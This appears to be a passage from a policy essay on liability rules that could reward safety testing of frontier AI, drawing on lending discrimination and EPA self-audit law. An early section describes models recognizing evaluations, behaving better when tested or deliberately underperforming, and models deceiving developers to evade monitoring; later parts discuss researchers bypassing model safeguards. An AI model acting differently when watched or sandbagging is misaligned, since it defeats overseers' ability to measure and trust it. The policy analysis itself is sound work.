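Critics of HUD's 2019 proposal could suggest comparing approval rates across groups as a better test than checking inputs. Frontier developers have no such figure to check because catastrophes are rare. Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe each year and another has a 1 in 100 chance. The chance of going ten years without one is about 99 percent for the first model and 90 percent for the second, so ten years without a catastrophe would provide almost no evidence of which model was on the market.

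Incident reports are the closest available substitute. New York and Illinois require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and California within 15 days. Illinois includes cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Reports of such cases could give useful warning before anyone dies. SB 3444 required no incident reports, but the protocol had to explain how the developer would respond to critical harm.

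Everything else depends on safety evaluations, which can be hard to interpret because models sometimes recognize that they are being evaluated. Some models have written, partway through a test, that they thought they were being tested.

A model can recognize a test without behaving differently during it. But suppose a model breaks its rules in 3 percent of cases when it detects no test and never when it detects one. If it detects 95 percent of tests, the measured rate will be 0.15 percent, 20 times too low. A developer running 1,000 tests would then have about a 22 percent chance of seeing no violations. A credit model doesn't have this problem, since it gives the same applicant the same score whether or not anyone is testing it. Matched testing in mortgage lending is a closer comparison, because a loan officer who spots a tester can behave better than usual.

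A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested affects the two halves of SB 3444's definition differently. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon mostly measures ability, so recognition distorts the result only if the model deliberately underperforms. A test of whether a model would commit crimes without human direction measures behavior, which recognition distorts most. Recognition would have little effect on a developer's eligibility under SB 3444, which did not depend on test results. It would matter much more under a shield that required a passing score, since a developer could gain protection it did not deserve if its model recognized the test.

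A developer can also have a good reason to redact a test result, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone build one. But the most informative results may be the most dangerous to publish, so outsiders might have to trust the developer about the tests that matter most.

SB 3444 would have let developers redact whatever was necessary to protect security, trade secrets or proprietary information. It did not require them to explain a redaction, show the full version to anyone or keep a copy. A company could have qualified for the shield with a report whose most informative results were blacked out. SB 315 requires developers to describe and justify redactions as far as they safely can, keep the originals for five years and let the auditor see everything. But it guarantees the attorney general only a redacted copy of the audit report, whereas SB 3261 would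 have let the attorney general inspect the full one.

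## Liability rules that could reward safety testing

The state laws on frontier models are too new to show whether protecting companies that test leads them to test more, but environmental law has a longer record. Since the 1990s, most US states and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have offered companies some protection when they find their own violations, and economists have studied the results.

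### What companies got for auditing themselves

A large plant can break environmental rules without anyone noticing. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) reports that Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points at its Texas facilities for possible leaks, which produced at least 4 million measurements. Companies feared that regulators could use the findings of a thorough audit to prosecute them. In the first section's formula, k is this extra liability that comes from having a record.

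State legislatures responded with two kinds of protection. An audit privilege keeps the audit report out of court, usually only if the company corrects what it found. Immunity waives penalties for violations that the company reports itself. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) counted 22 states with immunity laws, 20 of which also had a privilege, and four with a privilege alone. Another 17 states only reduced penalties, as EPA did.

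EPA opposed the state privilege and immunity laws. Its own Audit Policy, *Incentives for Self-Policing* (1995), divides a fine into two amounts, one for the seriousness of the violation and one to recover the money the company saved by breaking the rule. EPA waives the first amount if the company finds the violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and before EPA announces an inspection, and normally corrects it within 60 days. If the company finds the violation by chance, EPA reduces the first amount by 75 percent instead. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm don't qualify. EPA still collects the savings, because otherwise a company could profit by breaking a rule and then reporting it.

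### What companies disclosed

Nearly 28,000 facilities made disclosures under the policy between 1995 and 2020, according to an EPA count quoted in EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication. But Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the cases in the policy's docket from 1994 to 1999 with violations that regulators had found themselves, and they found that the disclosed violations were mostly minor. More than 90 percent of them concerned reporting or recordkeeping.

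The design of the discount may explain this. A company saves almost nothing by omitting a form, so EPA waives nearly the whole fine, but a company that skipped buying a pollution filter would still owe the price of the filter. Pfaff and Sanchirico also suggested that some companies disclosed small faults to distract regulators from bigger ones. A frontier developer that reported dozens of trivial flaws could have the same motive.

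### Effects on pollution

Guerrero and Innes compared toxic emissions and clean air inspections under different state laws, using 22,408 observations of 93 industries across the 50 states from 1989 to 2003. Their model controlled for fixed differences between each state's industries and for national trends.

| State law | Toxic emissions | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Audit privilege | 16% lower | 5–15% lower |
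| Complete immunity | 12% higher | 7–17% higher |
| Reduced penalties, small businesses only | 9% lower | Lower |

The emissions figures come from models that leave out the previous year's emissions. When those emissions were included, the long-run estimates were about 8 percent lower for privilege and 4.5 percent higher for immunity. The published version, *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes, 2013), reports the same pattern for privilege and sweeping immunity, but its abstract no longer mentions a benefit from reduced penalties.

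The immunity result makes sense, since a company that owes nothing after reporting a violation has less reason to prevent it. The privilege result is more surprising because Short and Toffel's *Turning Themselves In* found the opposite ranking for disclosure, with some evidence that state immunity laws led companies to report their own violations and none that privilege laws did. Both findings could be right if companies with a privilege audit, fix the problem and tell nobody, which would lower emissions without adding disclosures. But neither pair of researchers observed the audits, and states that passed privilege laws may have differed from other states in ways that changed over time.

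Evidence on the federal policy is weaker. *Self-policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford 2008) reports that Stafford's 2005 study of the policy's effect on hazardous waste violations found no significant effect on overall compliance.

### Whether protection works without inspections

The model in Stafford (2005), *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, predicts that protection will do nothing by itself. A facility audits only if

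A + p × R < p × s × F,

where A is the cost of the audit, p the probability of a violation, R the cost of confessing and correcting it, s the chance that an inspector finds it, and F the fine and cleanup cost if one does. This is nearly the same as the first section's formula, with s × F in place of L. If s is zero, the right side is zero, and no discount on R can make the audit worthwhile.

Most of the evidence supports the model. Short and Toffel assembled a national dataset on the Audit Policy for *Coerced Confessions* (2008) and its earlier version. They found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled them out for closer scrutiny. In *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007), Stafford found that, for hazardous waste, facilities that faced frequent inspections also disclosed more. But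 in 2006 other researchers found no sign that inspections or enforcement made companies more likely to use the policy.

Stafford also found that facilities that disclosed a violation were less likely to be inspected later, and that those with poor records gained most. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) found that facilities with good records gained most under the Clean Air Act. The studies cover different programs, so they may both be accurate, but Stafford's result is more worrying because a habitual violator could reduce its inspections by disclosing a minor violation.

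Toffel and Short also found that disclosing facilities later had better compliance records. In the next version of the paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008), this held only for facilities whose records were already clean. Managers who disclose violations may have decided to improve anyway, so the policy may not have caused the improvement.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010), the most relevant study for AI developers, examines when companies keep their promises to police themselves. It found that facilities under heavy surveillance were more likely to follow through and those with poor records were less likely, and it concluded that self-regulation can't replace enforcement. A developer that promises to follow its own safety framework is in a similar position, except that no inspector routinely checks what its model can do.

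### When liability pays a firm to learn

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, asked which liability rules lead people to find out how dangerous their activities are. Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. This gives the company the right incentive to investigate, because it must pay for all the harm that results from not knowing the risk. Under negligence, the incentive depends on what courts count as reasonable care.

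Suppose a developer's model has a 10 percent chance of containing a dangerous flaw that would cause $50 million of harm if nobody fixed it. The developer can investigate for $1 million and repair the flaw, if it exists, for $10 million.

- **Strict liability.** Without an investigation, the developer expects to pay 0.1 × $50 million = $5 million. With one, it pays $1 million + 0.1 × $10 million = $2 million, so it investigates.
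- **Negligence judged by what the developer knew.** A developer that never investigated would have had to spend $10 million on a repair to avoid an expected harm of $5 million. That isn't worthwhile, so a court would not call it careless, and it pays nothing. Investigating would cost it $2 million, so it stays ignorant.
- **Negligence that includes the decision to investigate.** A court sees that spending $2 million would have avoided $5 million of harm and finds the developer negligent for not looking. The developer investigates.

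HUD rejected a version of the second rule for housing in 2013, and the Illinois bill SB 3444 came close to adopting it for AI developers.

Strict liability might lead developers to withhold some models that do more good than harm, because they would pay for all the harm but capture only part of the benefits. It also gives a company worth $1 billion too little reason to learn about risks of $100 billion in harm, because the company couldn't pay that much. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticized SB 3444, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages in smaller accidents that could have become uninsurable catastrophes. Developers would then pay for the larger risk while they could still afford it. But judges and juries would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen.

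### Five rules and one lender

The example lender with $0.9 million at stake is the hard case because it faces weak enforcement. It has a 30 percent chance of a disparity. A test costs $0.1 million and a repair costs $1 million. If the lender finds a disparity and doesn't repair it, the test record adds $1 million to its liability. The table shows the lender's expected costs under five rules, in millions of dollars.

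| Rule | Without testing | With testing | The lender's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | 0.27 | 0.40 | No test |
| Privilege for test results | 0.27 | 0.37 | No test |
| Presumption against untested firms | 0.60 | 0.40 | Test and repair |
| Lower penalties for faults found and fixed | 0.27 | 0.40 | No test |
| Shield for published documents | 0.08 | 0.21 | Publish, no test |
| Shield for independent testing and repair | 0.27 | 0.50 | No test |

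Only the presumption makes testing financially worthwhile for this lender, because it is the only rule that raises the cost of not testing. The other rules reduce liability, and the lender has little liability to reduce.

### A privilege for test results

With a full privilege, k is zero. If the lender spent $0.1 million on a test, it would find a disparity 30 percent of the time and leave it alone, because $0.9 million of liability is less than the $1 million repair. Its expected cost would be $0.37 million, which is $0.1 million more than if it did nothing. When k is zero and repair costs more than L, testing never lowers the lender's expected cost.

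As the first section showed, a privilege can matter where enforcement is stronger and the lender can't predict the repair cost. But the federal lending privilege and most state audit privileges require the lender to correct the violation, so they would not help a lender that finds the repair too expensive.

The strongest objection to liability rules that reward safety testing is that victims lose evidence. An applicant refused a loan because of a scoring model can sometimes rebuild the comparison from loan files. Someone hurt by a frontier model can't rerun the developer's pre-release tests if the developer has since changed or withdrawn the model.

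### A presumption against firms that do not test

Suppose courts presumed that a lender that hadn't tested adequately could have found a less discriminatory model. The lender's expected liability would rise to $2 million, and testing would save it $0.2 million. A similar presumption could apply to a developer that released a model without checking whether it could help someone make a weapon.

The presumption needs to raise the untested lender's expected liability only to about $1.33 million to make testing worthwhile, but it can't do so if lawsuits are too rare. Suppose the $0.9 million reflects a 30 percent chance of a lawsuit, a 30 percent chance that the plaintiff wins and $10 million in damages. Raising the plaintiff's chance of winning to two in three brings the expected liability to $2 million. If the chance of a lawsuit is only 10 percent, even a certain win for the plaintiff would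 bring it to just $1 million, and the lender still would not test.

Once the lender has tested, its liability returns to $0.9 million, which is less than the cost of repair, so it repairs the model only because ignoring a documented disparity would cost it another $1 million. If legislators combined the presumption with a privilege for test results, this lender would test, find the disparity and leave the model unrepaired.

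Lenders could also undermine the presumption with shallow tests. Suppose a superficial review costs $0.02 million and never finds anything. If courts accept it, the lender's expected cost is $0.29 million, less than the $0.40 million for a real test and repair. If courts reject such reviews more than a third of the time, the real test becomes cheaper. A statute could help by specifying what to measure, such as approval rates by group. That is harder for frontier models because there is no agreed list of the tests that matter, and a fixed list would soon be out of date.

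### Lower penalties for faults found and fixed

The formula leaves out the damages or fines a lender can still owe for past decisions after repairing its model. Suppose these make up half of its expected liability. For a lender with $2 million at stake, testing would then cost $0.1 million + 0.3 × ($1 million + $1 million) = $0.7 million, more than the $0.6 million for not testing. Waiving past liability for lenders that repair their models lowers the cost of testing to $0.4 million, so the lender tests.

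With $0.9 million at stake, the same waiver lowers the cost of testing from $0.54 million to $0.40 million, but not testing is still cheaper at $0.27 million. This is consistent with most of the environmental studies, in which facilities under closer scrutiny were more likely to disclose violations.

Under a full waiver, people harmed before the repair lose their claims. EPA's policy avoids part of this problem because it reduces fines owed to the government without affecting private claims. The same approach could work in lending. If half of the past liability is fines and half is compensation, waiving only the fines brings the cost of testing to $0.55 million. The lender with $2 million at stake still tests, and the applicants keep their claims.

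A liability discount can also weaken prevention. Suppose the lender could avoid any disparity by spending $0.5 million when it first builds the model. It would do so if it faced $0.6 million in expected liability. With the full waiver, it can instead skip the careful design, test later and repair if necessary, at an expected cost of $0.4 million. Stafford's model predicts this shift for some polluters. The shift matters more when a fault can do irreversible harm before anyone finds it, as a flaw in a frontier AI model might.

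### A shield for published documents

Suppose the lender can publish a description of its testing policy for $0.05 million and gain a defense that succeeds nine times in ten. Its expected cost falls to about $0.08 million. Adding a real test costs another $0.1 million and can save at most $0.027 million, the remaining expected liability. The defense does more harm where enforcement is strong, because the lender with $2 million at stake would have tested without any special rule but can now publish a description instead, at a total expected cost of $0.11 million.

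A shield of this kind costs companies little and is easy for courts to apply. Publication can also help outsiders notice when a developer's plan omits an obvious risk. But legislators can require publication without giving anything in return, as California did for frontier developers. The shield also reduces the compensation victims can expect, by 90 percent in the lender's case if the model has a disparity.

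### A shield for independent testing and repair

Under this rule, the lender must hire an approved outside tester for $0.2 million and repair any disparity the tester finds. It is then immune from liability, including for past decisions. The expected cost is $0.5 million, which is too much for the lender with $0.9 million at stake. The lender with $2 million at stake, half of it for past decisions, now chooses the independent test, because doing nothing would cost it $0.6 million and testing and repairing on its own would cost $0.7 million.

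Dean Ball proposed a liability safe harbor for frontier AI in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies that the government authorizes and oversees would certify developers that volunteer, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. California's SB 813 followed a similar plan.

The main weakness is that certifiers depend on their clients. Suppose one certifier charges $0.2 million and passes every model. The lender with $0.9 million at stake would refuse an honest certifier, because $0.5 million is more than $0.27 million, but would hire the lenient one. The shield would then attract the companies that want protection from liability without fixing their models.

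Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some factories instead. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. A certifier of frontier models could work under the same rules, although a judgment that a model is safe is harder to recheck than a smokestack's emissions.

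Small developers would have trouble paying for the test. A lender with a tenth of the business might have $0.2 million at stake, the same as the price of the test, so the shield would not be worth buying. Its larger competitors would have the protection, and customers might treat a missing certificate as a bad sign. A legislature could subsidize tests for small firms, or let them rely on tests by the company that built the underlying model, as long as that company shares its results.

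### Protecting people who test from outside

Researchers, journalists and civil rights groups also test AI systems, often against the owner's wishes. A developer's terms of service may forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and the developer can close the account of anyone who tries. Researchers may also worry about violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, or copyright law's ban on bypassing digital locks.

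A safe harbor for these researchers protects the tester instead of the company whose product might cause harm. The other safe harbors reduce a company's liability and so can reduce its reason to look for problems. This one makes it more likely that someone else will find them. If outside tests raised the example lender's expected liability from $0.9 million to $1.4 million, not testing would cost it $0.42 million and testing $0.40 million, so the lender would run its own test. Outsiders can do some of the work that inspectors do in environmental law, and victims lose nothing.

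US law already protects some outside testing. The Supreme Court held in *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982) that a Black tester who posed as a renter could sue over a false answer about vacant apartments. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to look for discrimination. A federal judge held that merely breaking a site's terms of service would not violate the federal anti-hacking law, and the Supreme Court read that law narrowly the next year in *Van Buren v. United States*. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers, but a test for racial bias may not count as security research. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing.

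In October 2024, federal copyright officials declined to create an exemption for researchers who bypass the safeguards of generative AI models to study bias and other problems. They reasoned that the researchers' main obstacles, such as closed accounts, did not come from the ban on breaking digital locks. They were probably right, so an exemption alone would not have been enough to enable this research.

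Developers can remove more of the risk to researchers themselves. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) asks them to make a legal commitment not to sue researchers who follow reasonable rules and a technical commitment not to suspend those researchers' accounts. The second matters because a researcher can lose access halfway through a study without being sued. The paper suggests that independent reviewers could decide who qualifies, since developers choosing their own critics might favor lenient ones. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and other researchers, 2025) adds standard forms for reporting flaws and a way for developers to share reports, because a method that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

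Developers' strongest objection to protecting researchers is that a criminal trying to extract instructions for a weapon looks much like a researcher checking whether the model will give them. Software companies deal with a similar problem by setting rules for people who look for security flaws, such as staying away from customers' data and giving the company time to fix a flaw before publishing it. For the most dangerous subjects, a developer could fairly ask researchers to register first. A researcher who breaks the rules would lose the protection.

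Outsiders can test only the algorithms they have access to. Anyone with an account can test a chatbot, but the public can't submit thousands of made-up applications to a lender's scoring model, and nobody outside a company can examine a model it uses internally unless the company gives them access.
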